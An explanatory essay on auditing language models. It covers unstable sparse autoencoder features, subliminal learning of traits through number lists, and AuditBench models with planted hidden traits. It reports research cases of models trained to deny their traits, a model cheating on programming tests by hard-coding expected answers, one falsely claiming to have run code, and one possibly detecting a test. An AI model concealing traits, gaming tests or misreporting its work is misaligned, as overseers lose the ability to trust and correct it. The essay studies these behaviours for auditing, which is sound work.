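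Two training runs of a sparse autoencoder shared only 42% of their features. Across nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run's dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, two runs shared only 30%. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on how strongly features activate agreed more across runs than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features for each token.

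Many of the unshared features have sensible labels. One run produced a feature for "the" and other words common in legal language, and its label predicted well when the feature would be active. Its closest match in the other run responded to punctuation and short connecting words. An auditor could likewise find a feature for women in service jobs in one dictionary but not in another, even though the chatbot hadn't changed.

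More data might be expected to remove the disagreement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a study from October 2026, trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They used the same strict criterion for shared features. For the Gemma-2-2B model, the shared percentages were:

| Training tokens | With a sparsity penalty | With a fixed average number of active features |
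|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

The smaller autoencoders rebuilt activations nearly as well as the large one long before they had the same features, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that a dictionary is reproducible. Even the upper figures may overstate reproducibility, because in two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same position number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the two autoencoders started from the same random weights.

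Ghosh and colleagues also prove that autoencoders trained on smaller and larger samples will eventually converge on the same dictionary, provided that there is a single best dictionary and training finds it. If several dictionaries are equally good, we can't choose between them by collecting more data.

### Explanations that only have to work

One reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it lets us predict and control what a model does. Méloux and colleagues call this pragmatic view a reasonable option. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard their dictionaries as useful ways to divide up the activations, not as lists of the features a model truly uses.

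This reply does more than it seems to to support the claim that we have read a model's worldview, because a worldview has to be stable, extend to new questions and affect conduct, and we can test each of these by prediction. If we conclude from a model's activations that it treats caring as women's work, and that conclusion correctly predicts its advice about parental leave, it hardly matters how many circuits could produce the advice. New cases can also distinguish between rival explanations. If the hiring model marks down nurses because it links them with women, it should also mark down a female surgeon, which it shouldn't do if the reason is nurses' low pay.

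But auditors often look inside a model because they suspect it holds a view that its answers don't show. If two accounts predict the same behavior and only one includes a concealed prejudice, the pragmatic standard gives no reason to prefer either. The standard can justify claims about what the model will do, but not the claim that it has a hidden view.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think researchers should aim for more than prediction. They argue that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, consisting of computations over what it has learned to represent, and that this explanation is unique. In their sense, an account is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, so matching the outputs isn't enough.

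Their standard could rule out some of the 85 XOR circuits, which only had to give the right output. Whether it would help with the 159 mappings is less clear, since those already had to match the network when the researchers changed its intermediate steps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that any interpretation depends on the chosen level of abstraction, so even one circuit can have several interpretations. Even if there is a single true account of how a chatbot handles nurses, an auditor needs a way to recognise it.

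### Regions that reappear when features don't

Two dictionaries can also contain different features and still describe the same part of the activations. Suppose one dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first represents the activation (3, 1) with the amounts 3 and 1, and the second uses about 2.8 and 1.4. The two dictionaries share no directions, but both span the same plane, or two-dimensional subspace.

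The labels could matter a great deal to an auditor. If the first pair means "woman" and "nurse", the second pair would look like "female nurse" and "woman who is not a nurse". Only the second dictionary would then appear to contain a stereotype as a single concept, even though both describe the same activations.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that this happens in practice. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These runs agreed much more than Paulo and Belrose's did, but the model and layer were different, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions the autoencoders use to rebuild the activation. More training reduced the share of unstable features only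 up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable features mostly responded to superficial things such as punctuation and word fragments. Switching them off damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than switching off stable features, even though four times as many unstable features were switched off to compensate for their being active less often. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same subspace in every run.

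Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial activations to show how features could be unstable from run to run. They created the activations from 100 known features, 20 of which shared a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers don't claim that sharing a plane explains every unstable feature in a real model.

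The stable half of the dictionary is the most useful to an auditor, because a feature that reappears when training is repeated is unlikely to be an accident of one run. Repeating the training is a better check on a feature than asking whether its label makes sense. When the team trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, many features received labels that scored well, but hardly any features were stable.

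The reproducible subspace is less helpful because it is large. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features effectively occupied about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Knowing that an association lies in that space hardly narrows down which association it is. Unstable features also tend to be rare, and so are some of the prejudices an auditor might worry about. A feature for beekeepers could have almost no effect on average and still affect every beekeeper who applies for a loan.

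### Training a dictionary to be identifiable

It may be possible to change the training so that only one dictionary fits. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls identifiability a "bare minimum" requirement for many uses of autoencoders. Its definition requires two separate training runs to produce nearly the same dictionary and assign nearly the same amount of each feature to each text, apart from differences in the order and sign of the features.

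The first condition provably doesn't guarantee the second. When directions overlap, different amounts of the features can add up to the same activation, as with the nurse, France and carburettor features, which cancelled out in equal amounts. Both conditions hold approximately if the reconstruction error is small, the features occur in varied enough combinations, and directions that are active together are nearly at right angles to each other.

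Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the standard TopK design to bring it closer to these conditions. They allowed negative amounts, penalised overlap between directions that are active together, and had the autoencoder refine its amounts over several steps. The table shows how closely the active features matched between pairs of runs, where a score of 1 means they were always the same.

| Version | Artificial data with known features | Pythia 160M |
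|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 |
| With negative amounts | 0.487 | 0.631 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.487 | 0.526 |
| With several steps as well | 0.997 | 0.375 |

On artificial data, the full version is almost perfectly identifiable. On Pythia, a real language model, it does slightly worse than the standard design, and allowing negative amounts without the other changes works best. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution, since the full version rebuilds Pythia's activations more accurately than the others. Their method shows that identifiable dictionaries are possible in principle, but it doesn't yet provide one for a chatbot.

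Results can also be repeatable but incomplete. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, only 0.3% of features were unstable in an older design with a sparsity penalty, compared with 9.8% for TopK, but the older design explained 83% of the variance in the activations instead of 89%. An auditor who chose it for its consistency would leave more of the model's activations unexplained.

If the method worked on a chatbot, different auditors could at least agree on whether the chatbot has a feature for female nurses. They would still have to show that the chatbot uses this feature in its decisions, and that the feature belongs to a broader outlook on women and work.

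Some properties of a model may be identifiable but not interpretable. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, treat a text's passage through the layers as a process in time and derive a set of numbers that describes how the activations change. They prove that, under certain assumptions, anyone with enough samples can recover the same numbers, with an error that halves each time the number of samples quadruples. They call the result a fingerprint of the model and state that it is "not a legible decomposition", so two auditors could agree on every number without learning anything about what the model associates with nurses.

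## Traits carried by training data that does not mention them

An auditor who can't tell from a model's activations what it associates with nurses might inspect its training data instead. Text is easier to read than weights, and a developer could delete any document that expresses an unwanted attitude before training. Counting words in the data isn't enough, since OLMo 3 invented more female workers after fine-tuning on text that mostly paired their jobs with men. That text mentioned the jobs, but in other experiments, models have acquired a preference from data that never mentions what they come to prefer.

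### A preference for owls, learned from numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave this effect its name. It occurs in distillation, which means training one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). Their main experiment has five steps:

1. Give a model a system prompt, an instruction that comes before every conversation, telling it that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
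2. Have the teacher continue lists of numbers, with replies such as "285, 574, 384".
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the required format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining replies, without the system prompt. This is the student.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

Student models based on GPT-4.1 named their teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). This control matters because training on lists of numbers could by itself change how a model answers questions about animals.

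Preferences also passed to students through computer code and written reasoning about mathematics problems. A teacher that gave harmful answers likewise produced students that gave them, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data.

Cloud and colleagues then searched the data for traces of the traits by reading many examples themselves and prompting language models to act as detectors. Neither method reliably found any, so an auditor reading the lists for their meaning would have approved them.

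Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. This is the best evidence that the lists contain no general message about owls, since the Qwen student should have learned such a message too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved weights.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, loosens the condition slightly to the same "or behaviourally matched" base models. It also recommends that safety evaluations examine where models and their training data come from. A later result suggests that some transfer can occur even when this condition isn't met. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model on a million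 lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Llama model then named cats in a few per cent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same lists named them in 57–80%.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues prove that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

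Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, work out the direction of the first step in a simplified case. Their teacher differs from the untrained student only by a vector Δ added to its activations, as in steering, and the student has to learn that vector:

first step ≈ η F Δ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly changes to the vector affect the model's predictions on the training texts.

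Suppose Δ is (1, 1), and a larger second entry makes the model more likely to answer "owl" when someone asks about animals. The first entry strongly affects which numbers the model predicts, and the second affects them only slightly, so F has 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step is 0.1FΔ = (0.1, 0.01). The student was rewarded only for predicting the right numbers, but it also moved slightly towards owls, because the second entry affects both its number predictions and its answers about animals. In a model with different weights, the same entry might have nothing to do with animals.

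The theorem doesn't fully explain the experiment. It covers a single small training step, while even the smaller fine-tuning runs in Feng and colleagues' study took about 450 steps. Also, the owl-loving teacher has the same weights as the student before fine-tuning and differs only in its prompt, so a theorem about weights doesn't directly apply.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a way to close the second gap. In two open models, they found that the system prompt shifts the teacher's activations much as a steering vector would, and that fine-tuning gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference.

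Chen and colleagues' experiments also suggest why students usually need tens of thousands of lists. Training on the teacher's full probabilities for each token recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists, but training only on the tokens the teacher wrote failed to do so even with tens of thousands. Even a small dataset therefore contained enough information about the trait, but random variation in the teacher's choice of tokens obscured it.

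### Entangled and divergent tokens

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) summarises two proposals about which numbers transmit a trait. In the first, Amir Zur and colleagues found that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". This is probably because the directions for different tokens overlap, as features do in superposition. On this account, a teacher model that favours owls writes "087" slightly too often, and a student that learns to write "087" becomes more likely to write "owl". Putting "087" in a prompt can also make a model favour owls.

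Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that this can't be the whole explanation, because students still acquired the preference when the entangled tokens were absent from the training data. They attribute the effect to divergent tokens, which occur at the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would continue a list differently. After "285, 574", for example, a teacher that prefers owls might write 384, while one that prefers cats would write 391. When Schrodi and colleagues excluded these positions from training, most of the effect disappeared.

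If they are right, 384 is only a clue to which teacher wrote the list, not a code for "owl", and finding such clues requires comparing the predictions of several teachers. An auditor who had only the lists could not tell which numbers mattered.

Blank and colleagues object that divergent tokens show where the signal is but not how it becomes a preference, which their steering account is meant to explain. They tested this account on 16 animals. For four of them, including frogs and rabbits, the steering vectors didn't change Qwen's preferences, and none of the four preferences passed to a student model. But Feng and colleagues later got the preferences for frogs and rabbits to transfer strongly in the same model by changing the training settings, so the steering test is not a reliable way to rule out transfer.

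In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found another limit to the steering account. They trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the best steering vector they could train for the task reached only 48.8%.

A student may also acquire something less than a preference. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. Asked which animal they loved, the students named cats 39% of the time, nearly as often as students of a teacher that loved cats (42%) and much more often than the original model (8%). They seem to have learned to bring up cats, which is closer to an association than to an attitude. But the result doesn't hold for every subject. Students of a teacher that loved the colour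 crimson named it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it.

### Is it an artefact of low-rank adaptation?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is a by-product of one method of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that leaves each original table of weights W₀ alone and learns a correction to it:

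W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B is a tall, narrow table with r columns, and A is a short, wide one with r rows. The number r, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can have, and α sets the correction's strength. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while LoRA with rank 8 trains 16,000.

Nief and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B (the students) at different ranks on 10,000 lists of numbers. The table shows how often the students' answers named the teacher's favourite animal.

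| | Cat | Wolf | Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5% | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Rank 2 | 10.7% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Rank 8 | 39.0% | 20.8% | 10.9% |
| Rank 32 | 12.3% | 50.4% | 16.1% |
| Rank 64 | 10.6% | 46.3% | 21.4% |
| Rank 256 | 1.2% | 22.0% | 2.1% |
| Rank 512 | 1.8% | 10.3% | 0.9% |

The preference rises and then falls as the rank increases, in what Nief and colleagues call an inverted U. With full fine-tuning it disappeared.

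The effect also depended on the system prompt. These students trained with Qwen's default prompt, which begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." At rank 32, the student of the wolf-loving teacher named wolves 50.4% of the time with that prompt, 12.9% with an empty one and 19.9% with one that called it ChatGPT. The last two figures are above the 8.9% baseline, but they probably don't reflect any remaining effect of the numbers. Students trained with other prompts got almost the same results when the test prompt didn't match their training (13.0% with the empty prompt and 18.8% with the ChatGPT one).

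The researchers switched the LoRA correction on and off at individual tokens to locate the effect. Switching it on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the preference for cats and eagles, while switching it on everywhere else had little effect. An auditor who tested such a student with an empty prompt could therefore miss a preference that users with the default prompt would encounter.

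Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on a trait, but their results show that it can also be strong. When both training and testing used the ChatGPT prompt, a rank-8 student named wolves 97.9% of the time.

The challenge applies most directly to open-weight models, where Cloud and colleagues used LoRA at rank 8 and found inconsistent effects. Their strong and consistent results came from OpenAI's models, which they fine-tuned through the company's interface. OpenAI doesn't disclose the method behind it, so outsiders can't tell whether Nief and colleagues' explanation extends to those results. It could if the interface uses LoRA, but if the interface adjusts all the weights, the results are counterexamples.

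### The reply from tuning and more data

Feng and colleagues reply that the inverted U comes from using the same learning rate at every rank. Low ranks need a higher rate in this setup, so Nief and colleagues' low-rank students had barely picked up the trait. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the preference weakened steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

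Full fine-tuning also worked with enough data, and a student trained this way on a million lists named owls 86% of the time. The lists had to be different from one another. At higher ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes over 25,800.

Feng and colleagues hypothesise that a student with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorise the lists. More lists mean more to memorise, but adopting the teacher's preference helps the student predict all of them. If so, restricting the student's weights should have the same effect as adding data. Penalising large weight changes did strengthen the preference in high-rank students, which fits the hypothesis.

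These results show that subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA, so "artefact" is too strong. They are weaker evidence about ordinary training, because Feng and colleagues reported each setup at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference. A developer who didn't know about the preference would be more likely to choose the rate at which the student best predicted lists held back from training. When they chose the rate that way, students still acquired preferences for cats and dolphins at low ranks, but hardly any for owls or dogs at any rank.

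### From number lists to ordinary data

Few developers train chatbots on lists of random numbers, but related effects occur with more ordinary text. In phantom transfer, one variant, a teacher model that favours something, such as Catholicism, answers everyday instructions. A filter and a language model that has been told what to look for then remove the answers that refer to it, but student models trained on the remaining answers still come to favour it.

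In this case, a careful reader could find traces of the trait in the data. Feng and colleagues listed words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", and found them in about one answer in 200. A newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rejected about half of the sampled answers that contained such words, compared with 2% of the others. Students trained on a new dataset that Gemini had filtered named Catholicism about half as often at rank 1. Filtering with the newer model therefore reduced the effect, at least in this single run, but didn't remove it.

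In another variant, logit-linear selection, the teacher doesn't write anything. It scores existing pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, from sources such as the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange:

w = log [P(preferred) / P(rejected)] with the owl prompt − log [P(preferred) / P(rejected)] without it

If the preferred answer is three times as probable as the rejected one with the prompt and twice as probable without it, w is log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. A student trained on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the preference for owls. An auditor could read every selected pair and find nothing wrong, because the bias comes from which pairs the teacher left out.

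An auditor who suspected a preference for owls could also use this score to inspect a dataset, by checking whether the data becomes more probable when the model has an owl prompt. The auditor would need to have the right base model and suspect the right trait, and an innocent dataset about birds would probably score highly too. Amjith and colleagues use a method that does not require the data. They compare a student's weights before and after training and list the words that the change makes more likely. This identified the trait of nearly every student they trained.

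Dubiński and colleagues tested a trait closer to the associations that concern auditors. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained student models on lists of numbers it produced. The students answered in French 23.5% of the time when a prompt contained a woman's name from the teacher's training, and never when it contained a man's name or no name. A model can therefore pass on a tendency to respond differently to women's names through data that contains no names. A teacher that marked down female applicants might pass on that bias in the same way, but this experiment didn't test it.

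The conditions were unusually favourable to transfer. The researchers kept only the half of the lists most characteristic of the teacher, trained the student on the teacher's probabilities instead of just the tokens it wrote, and restricted LoRA to certain parts of the network. A student trained on the written tokens alone needed 4.5 million lists, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0%. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment, full fine-tuning didn't transfer the behaviour at any learning rate they tried.

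How often this happens in ordinary training is unsettled. Developers train models on the outputs of related models, where the effect is strongest. Dubiński and colleagues point out that commercial datasets are probably larger and more varied than theirs, which they think could strengthen the transfer, though they didn't test this. Mixing many sources might just as easily dilute one teacher's influence.

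An auditor who finds nothing objectionable in a dataset can report that it doesn't express an unwanted attitude. To judge whether a model could still pick up such an attitude from the data, the auditor would also need to know which model wrote or selected the data, what prompt that model was given, and how the developer plans to train on it.

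## What an audit can find and what it cannot rule out

An audit is a systematic search of a model for traits that its ordinary answers don't show. Outside auditors seldom learn how a developer produced its training data, so they usually have to examine the finished model. Audits of commercial chatbots are hard to evaluate because nobody has a complete list of the traits an audit should find. Researchers therefore plant traits in models and count how many an auditor discovers.

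### Fifty-six models with planted traits

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 traits in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some show in most conversations, such as flattering users or trying to make them emotionally attached. Others depend on the subject or the user, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or a habit of giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

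The researchers taught each trait in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant demonstrated the trait, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that testers had observed the trait in a fictional model, PRISM-4. During the audits, every model was told in its instructions that it was PRISM-4. The team also trained the models, at two levels of thoroughness, not to admit their traits when asked. Combining the 14 traits with two teaching methods and two levels of this extra training gave 56 models.

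The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, run as an agent that could chat with the target and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the trait. Another model compared the guesses with the true description, and the audit succeeded if any guess matched. The team ran 16 audits for each combination of target and tool, or 896 per tool.

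| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a varied batch of prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a varied batch of prompts | 53.2% |
| Finishing a reply that the auditor has begun, with a varied batch of prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an existing program that tests models in long conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

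Without the batches, the three best techniques were no better than ordinary chat (34.5–35.0%). The improvement came from having a second model write many different prompts, run them all on the target and return every response. On its own, the agent used the techniques poorly. It never tried text continuation in two thirds of the audits that offered it, and when it could choose how a reply began, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway.

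A varied batch covers many subjects without the agent having to suspect any of them. When the target that favoured Anthropic staff wrote users' messages, some of its invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated staff from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. It rarely found this trait through ordinary chat alone.

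Tools that read or change activations, such as sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, did less well. (Activation oracles, like natural-language autoencoders, describe activations in sentences.) These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but had little effect or lowered it on the others. A sparse autoencoder did help with one trait, scepticism about laws that regulate AI. The agent found this trait in 1 of 16 audits with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, which revealed features for AI governance. But it found the trait in 15 of 16 audits with each of two tools that used varied prompts.

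An agent can also fail to use good evidence that a tool provides. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into the code. The autoencoder found features for the format of programming contests in this model, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Honesty steering hurt the audits because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents spent their time following these up. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of the same tools.

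These rates don't show how often an audit would report a planted trait in a model without one, because every model tested had one. An audit also counted as a success if any of its ten guesses was correct. A real auditor would have to find out which guess to believe.

### Why documents were easier than demonstrations

Across all the tools, the agent found 51.3% of the traits when the model had learned them from documents and had the lighter training against admitting them. It found only 22.2% when the model had learned them from demonstrations and had the heavier training. In that second case, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

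With the best tool, varied prompts for continuing raw text, the agent identified 86.6% of the document-taught traits at the lighter level and 82.6% at the heavier one. Given the overall figure of 58.0%, its average for demonstrations must have been about 31%. Much of the difference arises because a model trained on 40,000 documents describing PRISM-4's behaviour can write another one, which describes the trait for the auditor. A model trained only on demonstrations has no such description to repeat, so the auditor has to provoke the behaviour, notice it and work out what the examples have in common.

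Models probably learn associations such as the one between "nurse" and "she" from text that contains the pairing rather than text that describes a model's behaviour. This is closer to learning from demonstration, so the lower success rates may be the better guide to how often an audit would find such a link.

### Fine-tuning a small share of the weights

An agent can miss a trait just because it never tries the prompt that brings it out. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) propose a test that doesn't require that prompt. The auditor fine-tunes the model on examples of a suspected behaviour but lets only a small, random share of the adjustable weights change. A model that already behaves this way in some situations should need only a slight adjustment to do so everywhere, while other models should need a larger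 one. The test can't tell the two kinds of model apart if all the adjustable weights can change, because both learn the behaviour, or if too few can change, because neither learns it.

The researchers measure this with a ratio:

recovered elicitability = (score after changing a share of the weights) / (score after changing all of them)

The score measures how strongly the model's replies show the behaviour. If a model scores 32 after the limited training and 50 after the full training, the ratio is 0.64. The auditor compares this ratio with the ratio for other models, or for other behaviours in the same model.

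Kane and colleagues first built five pairs of small models. In each pair, one model misbehaved, for instance by failing to mention an obvious danger, but only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its replies. The researchers tried ten ways of getting the models to reveal this, but none distinguished the misbehaving models from the well-behaved ones. Limited fine-tuning did, usually most clearly when 3–10% of the weights could change.

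They then tested the smaller versions of seven AuditBench models, based on Qwen3 14B. All seven had learned their traits from demonstrations and had the heavier training against admitting them. The fine-tuning examples showed a behaviour related to the trait rather than the trait itself. For the model that withholds help when a user might harm animals, the 200 examples showed an assistant pushing vegan food on people who had asked for meat dishes. All seven models learned the related behaviour more readily than the ordinary Qwen3 14B did.

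The team screened 13 models against two conditions it had set in advance, and these seven passed. When given prompts known to trigger its trait, a model had to show the trait more than half the time. It also had to show the trait more often than the ordinary Qwen model, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. The six that failed included one loyal to Russia, one that habitually promoted itself and one that tended to agree with mistaken users.

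The screening makes sense for an experiment, because a model that hardly has a trait is a poor test of whether a method can detect it. But it restricts the result to traits that are obvious once somebody knows where to look. The loyalty and the self-promotion were meant to be subtle, and an auditor of associations is usually looking for subtle leanings. A real auditor also couldn't screen this way, because it requires the prompts that trigger the trait.

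Seven models is also a small sample. A method that worked on only 65% of models like these would still succeed on all seven about once in 20 attempts. Kane and colleagues don't establish how often their test misses a trait or raises a false alarm. The test also needs examples of each suspected behaviour, and a positive result doesn't show when the behaviour occurs.

### Are natural traits like planted ones?

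A planted trait may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model's representations, often in ways researchers can interpret, whereas traits from ordinary training may be more diffuse. But some natural traits may be easier to bring out than a planted one, because nobody has specifically trained most chatbots to deny most of their biases. Subliminal learning shows that a model can also pick up a trait from data that neither describes nor demonstrates it, and AuditBench doesn't include this route.

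Kane and colleagues tested two traits that nobody had planted. One was Gemma 3 27B's tendency to express what looks like emotional distress after several turns of conversation. When only 15–25% of its adjustable weights could change, Gemma came close to the level of distress it showed after full training, but two other models of similar size didn't. Gemma also needed fewer adjustable weights to learn distress than to learn to answer in Greek or fill its replies with references to birds.

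The second trait was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's tendency to claim it had run code when it had no way to do so. With 5% of the weights, the model's ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0 for lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs. This is weaker evidence than the Gemma result, for which the researchers varied the model as well as the behaviour. Developers have good reason to train chatbots against both comparison behaviours, and that alone could make those behaviours slow to learn.

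A reader can recognise distress, false claims about code and most planted traits in a single conversation. Many biases, however, appear only as a difference in rates. In Hofmann and colleagues' invented trials, for example, the conviction rates for speakers of African American English and of standard English differed by less than seven percentage points, which no single verdict could reveal. By the usual statistical formula, an auditor would need about 800 trials for each dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. An agent that reads a few dozen conversations would almost certainly miss it, however good its prompts were.

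### The case against a complete audit

Better tools could improve all these success rates. There is also an argument that no audit could ever be complete, whatever the tools:

1. A complete audit would have to establish that a model has no objectionable association in any context where someone might use it.
2. There are too many combinations of concepts and contexts to test them all.
3. Testing a sample can show that failures are rare, but not that there are none.
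4. Examining the network's internal workings can't replace the missing tests.
5. Therefore, no audit can be complete.

The first premise is a definition, and one could reject it as too demanding. The next three are about what auditors can do.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose a model has 100,000 concepts. The number of pairs is

100,000 × 99,999 / 2 ≈ 5 billion

If a chatbot had 100,000 concepts, testing each pair once at 1,000 tests a second would take about 58 days. Testing every triple, such as a nurse who is foreign and gives orders, would take over 5,000 years, because there are about 167 trillion of them. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how many concepts a chatbot has, there is no agreed way to count them, and the testing speed depends on the budget.

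The pairs alone support the second premise only weakly, since a company with 58 times the computing power could test them all in a day. But testing each pair once isn't enough, because a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next and with the wording of the question. Collecting ten answers to each of 20 wordings would increase the time from 58 days to about 32 years.

The main obstacle is the number of possible contexts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different texts that are 1,000 tokens long is roughly 1 followed by 4,699 zeros. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, but even a tiny fraction of them would be far too many for any computer to run through the model.

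An auditor may not need to test each combination separately, because models generalise, so a result for nurses tells us something about midwives. If a model's treatment of jobs followed from a few general views, a few hundred well-chosen tests might predict the rest. The more coherent a model's worldview, the weaker the counting argument. But an auditor can't assume coherence in advance. The AuditBench model that had kind words for Anthropic staff gave everyone else normal feedback, so tests on other users would have predicted the wrong result for the staff.

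### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 tests, all representative of how people use the model, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03%

A failure rate of 0.03% would mean 300,000 failures in a billion conversations. This is again an illustration, and 0.03% is an upper limit, so the true rate could be zero. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure.

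The average can also hide a complete failure for a small group. If one user in 10,000 is a beekeeper, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no beekeepers. In that case, the model could refuse every beekeeper a loan without the audit detecting it. An auditor could get the same 0.03% limit for beekeepers by testing 10,000 of them, but only after suspecting that the model might treat them differently.

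The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. They may not if users change their habits after the audit, or if the model detects a test and responds differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have done the latter when it named the Implicit Association Test in its reasoning.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Looking inside the network could in principle avoid the sampling problem. An auditor who knew the mechanism behind a model's ratings of nurses could work out what it would do with applications they had never run. At present, Barez and colleagues see an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. The fourth premise is that auditors can't close this gap.

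Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) provide the best theoretical support in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, which analyses how the work of finding a circuit grows with the size of a network. In one version of the problem, the goal is to find a circuit within a size limit that gives the same output as the whole network on a single input. Trying every set of neurons quickly becomes hopeless, since 12 neurons have 4,096 subsets and 100 have about 10³⁰.

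Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard. If P does not equal NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. The problem stays hard even if the network is shallow or the auditor accepts a circuit that is only approximately the smallest. Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every input is closer to what an auditor wants, but that problem belongs to a class believed to be harder still. The proofs concern multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that is also a component of language models.

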